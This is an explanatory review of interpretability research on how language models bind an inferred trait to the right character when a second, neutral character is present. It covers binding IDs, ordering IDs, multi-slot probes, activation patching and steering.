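# How language models bind an inferred trait to the right character when a second, neutral character is present

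## Binding an inferred trait to one of two characters

In research on large language models, *binding* means keeping track of which property belongs to which person or thing in a text. A model that processes a story with several characters needs it to answer questions about any one of them. Most experiments on binding use texts that name the properties outright and give every character one. A less studied case has one character whose behaviour implies a trait, and a second character about whom the text gives no relevant evidence, as in this two-sentence story:

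> Mara found a wallet and handed it in with the cash still inside. Tom waited for the bus.

The word "honest" does not occur here. Most readers will still conclude that Mara is honest, since she could have kept the cash. They will conclude nothing of the kind about Tom, since honest and dishonest people wait for buses alike. Mara is the *trait-bearing character* and Tom is the *neutral character*. Four questions bring out what a reader has made of the two of them:

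- Is anyone honest?
- Who is honest?
- Is Mara honest?
- Is Tom honest?

Suppose that in a story Mara is honest and Tom is neutral, and a careless reader remembers both names and that honesty came up, but not whose it was. She can correctly answer "Is anyone honest?" She also gets "Is Mara honest?" right if she says yes whenever she is asked about a trait she noticed. On "Who is honest?" she has to guess between the two names, so she is right about half the time. The only question she reliably gets wrong is "Is Tom honest?", because she says yes to that too.

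Her mistake is a *spread*: she attributes the trait to the neutral character as well as to the trait-bearing one. A *swap* is the error of attributing it to the neutral character instead. *Correct binding* means attributing it to Mara and leaving Tom alone. A reader may also miss the trait altogether, which gives four patterns of answers:

| | Is anyone honest? | Who is honest? | Is Mara honest? | Is Tom honest? |
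|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct binding | Yes | Mara | Yes | No evidence |
| Spread | Yes | Both | Yes | Yes |
| Swap | Yes | Tom | No evidence | Yes |
| No inference | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |

A model that inferred nothing would still be right about Tom, the neutral character, so a correct answer about Tom is informative only if the model is also right about Mara. If the answer to "Who is honest?" must be a single name, the question can't show whether the model has also attributed honesty to Tom. A model that attributes honesty to both characters, but slightly more strongly to Mara, will answer "Mara".

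Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, make the distinction exact, though for models that process images. Their *feature code* $F$ records which features occur anywhere in a scene. Their *object code* $O$ records which objects occur, where an object is a particular combination of features. Anyone who knows the object code can work out the feature code, but not the other way round. They define the binding information in a model's internal representation $Z$ as the mutual information $I(O;Z)$, and they isolate the part that features alone do not explain:

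$$I(O;Z \mid F) = I(O;Z) - I(F;Z)$$

For this story, the feature code records only that Mara, Tom and honesty are present. That is enough to answer "Is anyone honest?", but it is consistent with three object codes: only Mara is honest (correct binding), only Tom is (swap), or both are (spread). If the three were equally likely, identifying the right one would take another $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$ bits.

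### The general binding problem

People can tell a red square and a blue circle from a blue square and a red circle, although both scenes contain the same colours and shapes. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) use this example in *Slot Machines* to introduce binding in language models. In psychology, the problem goes back mainly to Anne Treisman. According to the summary by Reuther, Chakravarthi and Hunt (2019) in *The eye that binds*, she and Garry Gelade proposed that attention joins visual features into objects, and that an object's features can trade places with those of another until attention reaches it. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, trace a simple form of the same problem in neural networks to Frank Rosenblatt in 1961. If some units respond to colours and others to shapes, a red apple with a green pear activates the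 same units as a green apple with a red pear. They argued that the inability to bind flexibly was the underlying reason neural networks generalised worse than people. Research on language models has since moved from whether they bind to how they do it. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found a working binding mechanism in every sufficiently large model they examined from two model families.

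### Stated traits and inferred traits

The sentence "Mara is honest" states the trait, so a model can answer questions about it by copying the word "honest". The wallet story has no such word, so the model has to infer the trait from the events (the wallet is found and handed in with the cash untouched) and then attach it to Mara. A wrong answer about Mara therefore does not show which step failed.

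People infer traits from behavior without being asked to. In *Spontaneous Trait Inferences From Behavior*, Bott, Brockmann and colleagues (2022) pooled 86 publications with 13,630 participants and found a moderate to large average effect ($d_z$ = 0.59). Psychologists have also tested whether people attach the inferred trait to the right person, using designs close to the story of Mara and Tom. In *The person reference process in spontaneous trait inferences*, Todorov and Uleman (2004) showed participants two faces and a sentence about one of them. Participants were later more likely to falsely remember reading the implied trait word when they saw it with the face of the person who had acted than with a control face.

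Ramos, Garcia-Marques and Hamilton (2018), in *Spontaneous trait inference and transference*, used names instead of faces, so their study is the closer parallel to a text. Their 52 students read sentences paired with names and later judged whether a given trait word had appeared in the sentence paired with a name. In the critical sentences, the word had never appeared. When the named person had performed the deed, students falsely recognised the trait it implied 52% of the time, against 35% for a trait implied by someone else's deed. When the named person had only talked about a friend's deed, they falsely recognised the implied trait 37% of the time, against 45% for the comparison trait, and the difference was not significant. The trait therefore attached to the doer and apparently not to the teller, although with only four critical sentences per condition the study could easily have missed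 a small effect.

Results with faces are more mixed. In *Two faces are better than one*, Goren and Todorov report that people can also bind an inferred trait to the face of someone irrelevant to the behaviour, which is a human version of spread. This binding is weaker than binding to the actor's face, but it can occur even after clear instructions that the person is irrelevant. Three of their experiments, which included both a relevant and an irrelevant face, found no such effect.

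Most work on language models has studied stated attributes. Bogdan and Lindsey partly depart from this by also studying inferred traits. To find where a model represents a trait, they used prompts that described eight characters in four sentences each. Each description implied one of 15 traits, such as "honest", without naming it. To test how the model uses a trait, they altered its internal state, but those experiments used only stated traits, in sentences like "Alice is tall".

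### Why a neutral character is a different problem

Feng and Steinhardt define a binding task as having $n$ entities and $n$ attributes, one for each entity. Their standard example places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asks which city one of them lives in. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) also uses two entity-attribute pairs and a query about one entity. Bogdan and Lindsey's characters all have traits as well, so none of these designs includes a neutral character like Tom.

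The second character's neutrality matters because most of the difficulty in ordinary binding comes from competition. In *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave models lists of $K$ entities, each assigned one task, and asked for the task of one entity. Recall fell as $K$ grew. A model that picks at random from the listed tasks is right with probability $1/K$, so at $K = 1$ it can always be right without binding, by repeating the only task listed. Eleven of the twelve models whose recall curves they measured in detail scored between 0.918 and 0.99 at $K = 1$. The wallet story also has only one trait to choose from, so it is like the $K = 1$ case with an extra name added.

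*Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) gives another reason to think that competing items cause many of the errors. Gong tested 15 pretrained models on the N-back task, which requires comparing the current item with the one $N$ places earlier. On most of the matches that the models missed, the attention heads that carry out the task had still attended to the correct item, but the content of competing items then corrupted the decision. The wallet story has no competing trait, so this kind of interference should not prevent a model from giving the right answer about Mara.

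The lack of a competing trait does not help with Tom, though, and may make errors more likely. A model that looks up Bob finds Thailand, but a model that looks up Tom should find nothing, even though the text contains a trait, honesty. The likely errors also change. In visual memory research, a "swap" error means reporting the feature of a non-target item, as *People with higher autistic traits show stronger binding for color–shape associations* explains, and in its experiments the other items have their own features. Tom has no trait that a model could wrongly assign to Mara. A swap here therefore requires the model to stop attributing honesty to Mara and to attribute it to Tom, whereas a spread only requires the model to attribute it to Tom as well.

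The right answer also takes a different form. The answer about Bob is "Bangkok", but the answer to whether Tom is honest is "the story gives no evidence". Answering "no" would also be wrong, because waiting for a bus is no sign of dishonesty. The object code of Huang and colleagues marks an object only as present or absent, so it cannot represent this third possibility. A "yes" about Tom is ambiguous, because a model might give that answer for any stranger on the general assumption that people are mostly honest. It counts as spread only if Mara's sentence made "yes" more likely.

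### What happens inside a transformer

Current language models are nearly all *transformers*. A transformer splits a text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, that is, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of *layers*. In the notation of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for studying the insides of these models, layer $l$ updates the vectors $x^l$ in two steps, leaving aside some rescaling:

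$$x^{l,\text{mid}} = x^l + \text{attention}(x^l), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{l,\text{mid}} + \text{feedforward}(x^{l,\text{mid}})$$

A token's *residual stream* is the vector it carries from layer to layer. Both steps add to this vector rather than replacing it, so later layers can still use what earlier layers added.

The feed-forward step processes each token separately, while *attention* moves information between tokens. Attention compares the vector at the current token with the vectors at other tokens, weights each one by how well it matches, and adds a weighted mixture of their content to the current token. Any information about Mara that reaches Tom's sentence, or a question at the end of the text, has to get there through attention.

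A *causal mask* lets a token draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. When the model processes "Mara", the wallet has not yet appeared, so no layer can encode honesty in the vector at that word. The evidence comes only in "handed it in with the cash still inside", so the first vectors that could encode the trait are at those words or the full stop. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) makes the same point with "Tim loves tea", where the model cannot copy "tea" back onto "Tim". A model therefore needs some way to connect the later tokens with the earlier name. Feng and Steinhardt's binding IDs, a kind of shared tag, are one candidate.

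The mask also makes the order of the two sentences important. Tom's tokens come after Mara's, so they can attend to everything about the wallet. If Tom's sentence came first, his tokens in it could hold no information about her honesty, and the trait could spread to him only at later tokens, such as those of the question.

### Probes, activation patching and steering

Researchers also examine a model's *activations*, the numbers that the network computes while it processes a text, because the model's answers do not show how it arrived at them. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict some property from these numbers. Bogdan and Lindsey, for instance, took the residual stream at the full stop of every sentence, from layer 45 of 64 in Qwen3-32B. They trained linear classifiers on it to predict which of the 15 traits a character had, and tested them on prompts not used in training.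 A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but does not show whether the model uses it.

*Activation patching* tests whether a model uses the information in its activations. Researchers run the model on a source text and a target text, copy the activations at chosen tokens from the source run into the target run, and see whether the output changes. The choice of texts determines what the experiment can show. When Bogdan and Lindsey copied the activations of "Alice is tall" into a run on "Alice is funny", the model's output moved towards "yes" on whether the list contained anyone tall. This tested only whether the model registered that someone was tall. To test binding, they used pairs of texts in which two characters swapped traits, so both texts had a tall character but not the same one. When they patched the activations at the tokens describing these characters,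 the model's answer to who was tall shifted towards the other name.

In *steering*, researchers add a vector to a model's activations while it runs. They commonly compute the vector by averaging the activations over many texts that have one trait and subtracting the average over texts that have a different trait, then scale the result. If the output changes in the expected direction, the vector affects something the model uses. However, a vector that is too strong can disrupt the model in general. Bogdan and Lindsey scaled their vectors down to a tenth because stronger ones led the model to give a character's trait as "unknown". They also steered in the opposite direction and compared the two results, to avoid mistaking general disruption for an effect of the trait.

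## How a model infers a trait and where it stores it

Researchers can also use the difference of averages from steering to measure a trait. Used this way, the difference is a *trait direction*. Researchers compare the activations on a new text with it to estimate how much of a trait, such as honesty, the text conveys. For an inferred trait like Mara's, a direction is useful only if it responds to what she did with the wallet.

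### Extracting a trait direction

Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, extracted directions for 385 traits from Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. They treated each trait as a scale with two opposite ends, such as joyful and miserable. For each scale, a language model wrote ten scenarios in which people at the two ends would behave differently, without mentioning either end. Qwen then responded to each scenario while playing a fictional character known for one end of the scale. With five characters per end and three attempts each, this gave 150 responses per end, and another model scored how clearly each response expressed the trait. The researchers kept the clear cases. They averaged the layer-20 activations over the tokens of each response, and then over all the responses for each end. The trait direction is the difference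 between the two averages:

$$d = \bar{a}_{\text{miserable}} - \bar{a}_{\text{joyful}}$$

Subtraction cancels whatever the two sets of responses have in common, such as the scenarios and the first-person style. But the instructions named a character as well as a trait, so a direction might reflect the particular characters more than the trait. To check this, Geng and colleagues computed several directions for the same trait, each from a different pair of characters. These directions had a median correlation of 0.595 with one another, while directions for different traits were almost uncorrelated (0.003).

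They also compared the directions with 77.4 million ratings that volunteers gave fictional characters, in which some traits tend to go together and others tend to exclude each other. Across 73,920 pairs of traits, the similarity of two traits in the model correlated with their similarity in the human ratings at 0.765, and at 0.708 after the researchers removed pairs of near-synonyms. Two broad dimensions, roughly intellectual competence and social warmth, accounted for 59% of the variation among the 385 directions, so a high reading for honesty may partly reflect a generally favourable impression of the character.

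### Evidence that directions respond to meaning

Geng and colleagues also tested the directions on another kind of text, lines from Wikiquote spoken by 256 fictional characters. None of these characters had been used to extract the directions. Each had at least 300 words of dialogue, with almost no explicit trait words. For each character, the researchers averaged the layer-20 activations over the lines and correlated the average with each of the 385 directions. They compared this profile with volunteers' ratings of the character. The median correlation between profile and ratings was 0.328, and 94.9% of the characters had a positive correlation. When the researchers randomly shuffled the traits 10,000 times, the median never reached 0.328.

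The agreement is clearly better than chance, but a correlation of 0.33 accounts for only about a tenth of the variance. Some of the agreement might also come from recognition, since a model could recognize Michael Corleone's lines from its training data and recall his reputation without inferring anything from what he says. The mismatches suggest that recognition is not the whole explanation, because the readings followed how characters talk even where this differs from who they are. Aladdin's clever talk produced a studious and disciplined profile, while people rated him as a spontaneous goof-off. A model that only recalled his reputation should not have made this mistake.

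The experiment shows that a model can infer traits from text that does not name them. It does not test binding, because each passage contained only one character's words. Mara's story is also narrated, so a direction that tracks how a character speaks may respond less well to its account of what a character did.

Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, tested the role of wording more directly. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that represents a model's activations as a combination of a few active *features* from a very large set. For each of the Big Five personality traits (agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion, neuroticism and openness), a language model generated 500 pairs of sentences. The sentences in each pair began with the same situation and ended with opposite reactions. In one pair, a boss is counting on the narrator to finish a project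 that day, and the narrator either organises the work carefully or puts it off. The researchers looked for features that were active much more often on one kind of reaction than on the other.

Their conscientiousness feature was active in 347 of the 500 high-trait sentences and 31 of the low-trait ones. They then rewrote the sentences with different vocabulary and syntax but the same meaning, and the counts were 349 and 20. The neuroticism feature separated the two sets less well after rewriting, with its high-trait count falling from 322 to 252 and its low-trait count rising from 48 to 101. For all five traits, the gap between the two counts after rewriting stayed above the 80-sentence minimum the researchers had set.

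A feature that depended on one particular word would have failed this test, but one that responds to a family of related words could still pass, because many of the sentences nearly name the trait. One high-agreeableness reaction, for example, includes the phrase "warm, empathetic support". The wallet sentence contains no near-synonym of "honest", so the model has to infer more.

The conscientiousness feature peaked mainly on full stops. A full stop has no trait meaning of its own, so activity there probably reflects the whole preceding clause. The causal mask lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens, which makes the end of a clause a natural place to summarise it. The other four features peaked partly at these boundaries and partly on words that suggest the trait, such as "gently" and "empathy" for agreeableness.

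Research on emotions has gone further in keeping the target word out of the text. Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) extracted vectors for 171 emotions from stories written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *World Properties without World Models* (2026), the instructions banned the emotion's name and its direct synonyms. The stories had to convey the emotion through actions, sensations, dialogue, thoughts and the situation. Models do not reliably follow such a rule. Of 1,300 texts generated for an independent replication, 493 were unusable, almost all because they named an emotion.

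Even a text that obeys the rule and omits the trait word contains words that often accompany it. "Wallet" and "handed it in" probably occur near "honest" in a model's training data, and a direction might respond to that association alone. *World Properties without World Models* addresses this problem for emotions by comparing two directions. It computes one from stories, as in the original method, and the other without stories, by taking a fixed vector for the emotion word and subtracting the average vector for eleven other emotion words. To the extent that the second direction identifies the emotion in a story as well as the first does, word associations are enough to explain the success. The same comparison would be informative for honesty.

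The texts used to extract a direction can also introduce errors, because the direction may reflect the habits of the model that wrote them. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) tests for this with two open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Each model wrote nine stories for each of the 171 emotions, and the study runs both models on both sets of stories. A result that holds for only one set is more likely to come from the stories than from the emotion.

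### Detecting a trait and steering with it

A direction can detect a trait well and still have little influence on what the model does. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, compared the two uses in Llama 3.3 70B. They had the model answer a 50-item Big Five questionnaire in the role of 406 fictional characters and explain each answer. The answers gave every character a score $s$ on each trait, and the explanations served as a description of the character. The researchers then gave these descriptions back to the model, recorded its activations $a$, and fitted a linear equation for each trait at each layer:

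$$s = w^\top a + b$$

The weights $w$ are the trait direction. This method also uses intermediate scores, whereas a difference of averages uses only the two extremes. The directions clearly separated adjectives associated with the high end of a trait from those associated with the low end, and did so best in the middle to late layers.

Steering gave less consistent results. Frising and Balcells gave the model ten statements, such as "I make friends easily" and "I have little to say", and had it choose the five that best fitted its persona. Adding the extraversion direction shifted its choices towards the outgoing statements, and subtracting it shifted them towards the reserved ones. When the prompt also described an extraverted character, steering had no observable effect. It also made little difference to open-ended answers, although they point out that personality may show only subtly there.

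Zhang and colleagues had more success, partly because they selected their features for their effect on the model's output. Steering with the extraversion feature raised the proportion of extraverted choices from 0.446 to 0.661, and steering against it lowered it to 0.397. The openness feature had hardly any effect. Steering with it moved the proportion from 0.521 to 0.544, and steering against it moved it to 0.516. They also describe a conscientiousness feature that was active in 88.4% of high-trait sentences and only 9.6% of low-trait ones, but steering with it barely changed the model's answers.

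Both teams steered the personality that the model itself adopted, and Mara is a character in a story, so the results may not carry over to her. But explicit evidence in the prompt overrode steering in Llama, and the same could happen with the wallet story, which is also explicit evidence about a character. If adding a dishonesty direction did not change a model's answer about Mara, this would therefore be only weak evidence that the direction plays no part in the answer.

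### A probe for several characters at once

In the experiments described so far, each text concerned a single character. Bogdan and Lindsey tested whether one token can carry the traits of several characters at once. They used their 10,000 prompts, each containing eight four-sentence character descriptions. Each description implies one of 15 traits. Mark, for example, has "never been good at poker" because his face gives everything away. They examined the 32 full stops in each prompt because preliminary tests had suggested that full stops carried trait information more reliably than random tokens.

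An ordinary linear probe reads a trait with one set of weights, which works poorly if "the current character is honest" and "the previous character is honest" correspond to different directions. The *multi-slot probe* therefore contains $K$ linear classifiers, called *slots*, each of which can learn to read the same 15 traits differently. For each character in the list, a *router* sets how much each slot contributes to the prediction at a given token.

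In symbols, let $h$ be the activation at some full stop, and let $e$ be the character whose trait the probe is to predict. The router for that character, $R_e$, turns the activation into one weight per slot:

$$\alpha_e = \text{softmax}(R_e^\top h)$$

The softmax function converts a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Each slot $k$ has its own weights $W_k$, which it uses to compute a score for each of the 15 traits:

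$$z_k = W_k^\top h$$

The probe then combines the scores of all the slots, weighted by the router, and converts the totals into probabilities:

$$p_e = \text{softmax}\left(\sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_{e,k}\, z_k\right)$$

In an invented example with two slots, suppose Alice is honest and Bob, who comes next, is brave. At a full stop in Bob's description, the first slot gives "brave" a score of 4 and "honest" a score of 0, while the second gives "honest" 4 and "brave" 0. If Alice's router assigns the slots weights of 0.1 and 0.9, the totals are 3.6 for "honest" and 0.4 for "brave", so the probe predicts that Alice is honest. If Bob's router assigns the opposite weights, the probe predicts from the same activation that Bob is brave.

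Nobody tells the probe what each slot is for. Training adjusts the routers and the slots together to make the predictions as accurate as possible, and the researchers then examine which slot each router favours at which tokens. Bogdan and Lindsey repeated the procedure with different numbers of slots and with two models besides Qwen3-32B:

| Slots | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct |
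|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.7% | 28.7% | 29.7% |
| 2 | 47.0% | 44.1% | 46.6% |
| 3 | 54.2% | 49.7% | 51.0% |
| 4 | 56.3% | 50.3% | 51.0% |
| 5 | 57.9% | 50.2% | 50.8% |

Random guessing among 15 traits would be right about 6.7% of the time. The accuracies in the table are averages over every combination of a full stop and a character introduced by that point, so they may look low for a successful probe. Of the 144 combinations in each prompt, 32 involve the character the text is currently describing, 28 involve the one just before, and 84 involve someone further back. A probe that was always right about the current character and guessed about everyone else would score about 27%, and one that was also always right about the previous character would score about 46%. These figures are close to the actual results with one slot and with two, which suggests that the second slot mostly adds information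 about the previous character.

The results at individual positions fit this interpretation. With four slots, the probe was nearly perfect on the character being described and highly accurate on the one before. Accuracy dropped for characters further back, except that the trait of the first character in the list remained readable deep into the passage. This pattern does not seem to be an artefact of the probe's unusual design, because Bogdan and Lindsey found broadly the same one when they trained a separate linear classifier for every combination of full stop and character. The overall accuracy of these classifiers was 50.3%.

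*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) is consistent with the idea that later tokens carry only part of what came before. The study gave models texts about objects in several boxes and examined the residual stream of the last token before the answer. That token did not encode the contents of all the boxes. Instead, the model gathered the relevant information once it was clear which box the question concerned. The comparison is loose, because inferred traits differ from locations that a text states and then changes. Still, there is no reason to expect a complete record of every character at the end of a story.

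### Current-entity and prior-entity slots

The routers used the slots consistently. One slot, which Bogdan and Lindsey call the *current-entity slot*, predicted each character's trait on that character's own tokens. Another, the *prior-entity slot*, predicted the first character's trait on the second character's tokens, the second's on the third's, and so on.

The two slots read largely different directions in the activations. Their weights correlated at only .11, where 1 would mean the weights were the same up to scale. The relations among the traits also differed, so "honest" could, for example, be close to "nurturing" in one slot but not in the other. Bogdan and Lindsey measured the similarity between every pair of traits within each slot, and the two sets of similarities correlated at just .34, so the prior-entity slot is not simply a rotated copy of the current-entity slot.

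Because the two slots are separate, finding Mara's honesty in the activations on Tom's tokens is not enough to show that the model represents Tom as honest. The information may be in the prior-entity slot, as a record about Mara. If the trait had spread to Tom, the current-entity slot would indicate honesty on his tokens. An ordinary probe trained on Tom's tokens to predict Mara's trait could not distinguish these two cases. Bogdan and Lindsey tested in separate experiments whether the model uses the prior-entity record to answer questions.

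### Two speakers

In another version of the experiment, the user and the assistant took turns describing characters. The same two slots appeared, and they followed the order of the descriptions regardless of who was speaking. A character described by the user occupied the current-entity slot during the user's turn and the prior-entity slot during the assistant's next turn. Characters described by the user remained readable slightly longer than those described by the assistant. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that later training may have taught the model to base its replies on what the user has just written.

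The conversations also produced a slot for characters whom the same speaker had introduced in earlier turns. This kind of structure was less stable and varied between model families, and the slots were no longer cleanly divided when one turn described several characters. Whether speakers described other people or themselves made no detectable difference, including in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and the much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct.

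Emotion vectors raise a similar question about whose state they measure. If a user is upset, a sadness reading on the assistant's turn could reflect the user's sadness or the tone of the assistant's reply. Sofroniew and colleagues found that readings at the assistant's position in Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a correlation of only 0.11 with the user's emotion. In a replication with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, the correlation was 0.63. Models evidently differ in how much they separate the two speakers' emotions.

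The higher correlation is not necessarily a binding error, because a reply to someone who is sad may well be sad in tone. Traits do not pass between people in this way, so Mara's honesty does not make Tom honest. Emotions may also change from one sentence to the next, whereas Mara's honesty should last, so the model must be able to recover it after the story has moved on to Tom. Good separation of emotions in Sonnet is encouraging for traits, but it doesn't show that a model also keeps lasting traits apart.

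### Mara's trait on Tom's tokens

If the slots work the same way in the wallet story, the current-entity slot should indicate honesty at the full stop after Mara's sentence. At the full stop after Tom's, the prior-entity slot may record that the previous character is honest. Mara is also the first character in the text, and the first character's trait tends to persist. Adding a third character between Mara and Tom could separate these two effects, which is impossible with only two characters.

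All of this is extrapolation because every character in Bogdan and Lindsey's study had a trait, so they could not measure the current-entity slot on a neutral character's tokens. On Tom's tokens, the slot might give low scores to all 15 traits, weakly indicate "patient" because he is waiting, or indicate honesty. Only the last result would suggest that honesty had spread to him from the other character.

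Their probe could not answer this question without changes. Its final softmax divides a total probability of 1 among the 15 traits, with no option for "no evidence", so it assigns trait probabilities even to a character with no trait. A probe for the wallet story would need neutral characters in its training data and a sixteenth category for them.

The texts also differ in length and formatting. Bogdan and Lindsey gave each character four sentences of evidence, with a name and a colon before them and a line after them announcing the end of the description. Mara has one sentence, and only a full stop separates her from Tom. The model may therefore infer her trait less strongly, and the switch between characters may be less distinct.

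## How a model marks which name and attribute belong together

To answer a question about Mara's honesty, the model must connect the name "Mara" with the record of honesty at the end of her sentence. Feng and Steinhardt proposed in 2023 that models do this with shared tags, which they called *binding IDs*. The model adds a tag to the name and a corresponding tag to the attribute. When a question contains the name, the model looks for the attribute with the matching tag.

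The idea is easiest to follow with stated traits, as in "Mara is honest. Tom is brave." If $Z$ is the activation at a word, the hypothesis is that

$$Z_{\text{Mara}} = f_E(\text{Mara}) + b_E(1), \qquad Z_{\text{honest}} = f_A(\text{honest}) + b_A(1)$$

$$Z_{\text{Tom}} = f_E(\text{Tom}) + b_E(2), \qquad Z_{\text{brave}} = f_A(\text{brave}) + b_A(2)$$

The $f$ terms encode content (the specific name or trait). The $b$ terms are the tags. They depend only on which pair the name or trait belongs to, so the first pair would have the same tags if it were Alice and "funny". The tag on a name and the tag on its attribute can be different vectors, as long as the model can match them.

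In an invented example, each tag is a single number, +1 for the first pair (Mara and "honest") and −1 for the second (Tom and "brave"), and the model matches a name to an attribute by multiplying their tags. When the model is asked about Tom, his tag times the tag on "brave" gives +1, and his tag times the tag on "honest" gives −1, so the model answers "brave". If a researcher then subtracts 2 from the tag on "honest" and adds 2 to the tag on "brave", the words still have the same content, but the model should now answer that Tom is honest and Mara is brave.

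### Swapping content and moving positions

Feng and Steinhardt tested the hypothesis mainly on LLaMA-30B, with their texts about two people who live in the capitals of two countries. If the hypothesis is right, everything about a country that affects the answer should be in the activations at that country's token. They call this *factorizability*. They ran the model on a second text with different people and countries, and used its first country's activations to replace those of the first country in the original text. The copied activations should contain new content but the same tag, because each country belongs to the first pair in its text. As predicted, the model answered that the first person lived in the new country's capital, and its answer for the second person stayed the same. The researchers held the activations at later tokens fixed, so the copied activations could not have affected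 the answers by changing those.

They also replaced the first name and the first country together. The model then gave the new country's capital for the new name. When they asked about the original name, the model gave roughly equal probabilities to all the candidate answers.

Feng and Steinhardt tested *position independence* to rule out a simpler explanation, that the model pairs each name with the nearest country. LLaMA models supply position information during the attention step instead of storing it in the residual stream, so a researcher can change where a token appears to be without changing its vector. They shifted the names' apparent positions in stages until the two had traded places, and the answers hardly changed. Moving a country to a later position made it slightly more likely to be the answer, whichever person the question was about. They treated this as a general bias towards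 later attributes and corrected for it by subtracting each attribute's median log probability.

### Exchanging the tags

A more direct test changes the tags and leaves the content alone. Nobody can observe a tag by itself, but it is possible to estimate the difference between two of them. Feng and Steinhardt averaged the activations of the second country over 500 texts and subtracted the average for the first country. The countries varied from text to text, so their content should cancel out, leaving

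$$\Delta_A = b_A(2) - b_A(1)$$

Adding $\Delta_A$ to the first country and subtracting it from the second exchanges their tags. The same procedure works for names. The researchers scored the model's answers against the original text, so an accuracy near zero means that the two people had traded cities:

| Question about | No change | Country tags exchanged | Name tags exchanged | Both exchanged |
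|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Second person | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Swapping both sets of tags restores the original answers because the tags match again. Random vectors of the same length had no effect, and accuracy stayed at 0.97 or above.

The altered bindings also changed the model's answers when it had to reason from them. In a harder version, the question added facts, such as that the person living in Paris likes tan, and LLaMA-65B had to say which colour someone in the text liked. Exchanging one set of tags cut its accuracy from 0.7–0.8 to about 0.25, and exchanging both sets restored it.

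Feng and Steinhardt then tested which vectors can serve as tags. In LLaMA-13B, they removed the difference between the two pairs' tags, which reduced accuracy to chance, and added other vectors in its place. Random vectors did not work as tags, but many combinations of real tag differences did, including some with negative coefficients. Accuracy recovered when the two new tags were far apart but stayed near 50% when they were close together. The tags therefore seem to come from a continuous subspace in which the model easily confuses nearby vectors. It could mix up two characters with similar tags even if it had represented both their traits correctly.

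Tags also transfer between tasks. On texts with three people and three countries, accuracy was 0.88 with the task's own tag differences, 0.87 with differences from a task that names both people before either country, and 0.80 with differences from a task about favourite fruits. Without any tag differences, accuracy was 0.30.

Tags cannot explain binding in at least one case, a multiple-choice task in which Tulu-13B had to track which letter stood for "Positive" and which for "Negative". Copying the activations at the end of each option from a text with the letters reversed was enough to reverse the model's answers. The copied words and their tags were the same in both texts, so the activations must have contained the letter itself. Feng and Steinhardt call this *direct binding*.

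### Ordering IDs

The experiments on tags don't establish what a tag encodes. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, argue that it is largely an *ordering ID*, a record of whether an item came first, second or later. They gave Llama2-7B lists of seven objects in seven boxes, each followed by an unfinished phrase such as "Box Z contains the". One list began with the coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. They recorded the activation at the box's letter in the final phrase and applied *principal component analysis*, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers, the activations lined up along the first of these directions in the order the text had introduced the boxes.

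They then moved the activation for Box Z along that direction in equal steps. The first step changed the model's answer from "coffee" to "stone", and the second changed it to "map". But the steps did not always match places in the list. The third left the answer at "map", and the fourth changed it to "string", the fifth object, skipping the coat in fourth place. Dai and colleagues suggest this happens because each place in the order covers a range of values, so a fixed step can land in the same range or skip the next one.

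The direction encodes the order of items rather than how far into the text a token is. Putting filler phrases of different lengths before the list changed every token's position but not the order, and the values along the direction had almost no correlation with the length of the filler. In another check, the researchers broke the connection between objects and boxes with wording such as "I see apple, somewhere else there is Box E". The values for the objects and the boxes still correlated strongly. The direction therefore records order even when there is nothing to bind, which suggests that marking pairs is not its only function.

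This study examined only the tokens of the question, so it could not show how a model records order while reading the text. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, examined the text itself. Their passages ran to several sentences and gave each person or thing more than one attribute, such as where Jose was born and where he lives now. From each attribute's token in layer 15 of Llama3-8B-Instruct, they could decode two numbers almost perfectly, one for the entity the attribute belonged to, counted in order of appearance, and one for the kind of relation. When plotted along the two best directions, the attributes formed a grid with one cell for each combination of entity and relation.

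To test whether the model uses the grid, researchers moved an attribute's activation around it. The model favoured the attribute most when its activation was in the correct cell, and less as the activation moved away from that cell. Disturbing the activations along the grid's directions reduced accuracy, while disturbing them along random directions had little effect.

### Telling the two accounts apart

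In most of these texts, the attributes appear in the same order as their entities, so a tag shared by a pair would behave the same as a number for the pair's place in the order. The test of position independence doesn't distinguish the two either, because a model could compute that a country is the second one as it processes the text and store "second" in the vector, which would keep that number wherever a researcher moved it. Tags that mean "first" and "second" would also transfer easily between tasks.

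The accounts disagree when the number of attributes differs from the number of entities. Suppose the wallet story began with Tom:

> Tom waited for the bus. Mara found a wallet and handed it in with the cash still inside.

Mara is now the second character, but honesty is still the first trait. A model that numbers characters and traits separately and then matches the numbers would wrongly give honesty to Tom, while a model that tags honesty with its owner would give it to Mara in either order. If a model made this swap only when the neutral character came first, that would be good evidence that it matches by counting.

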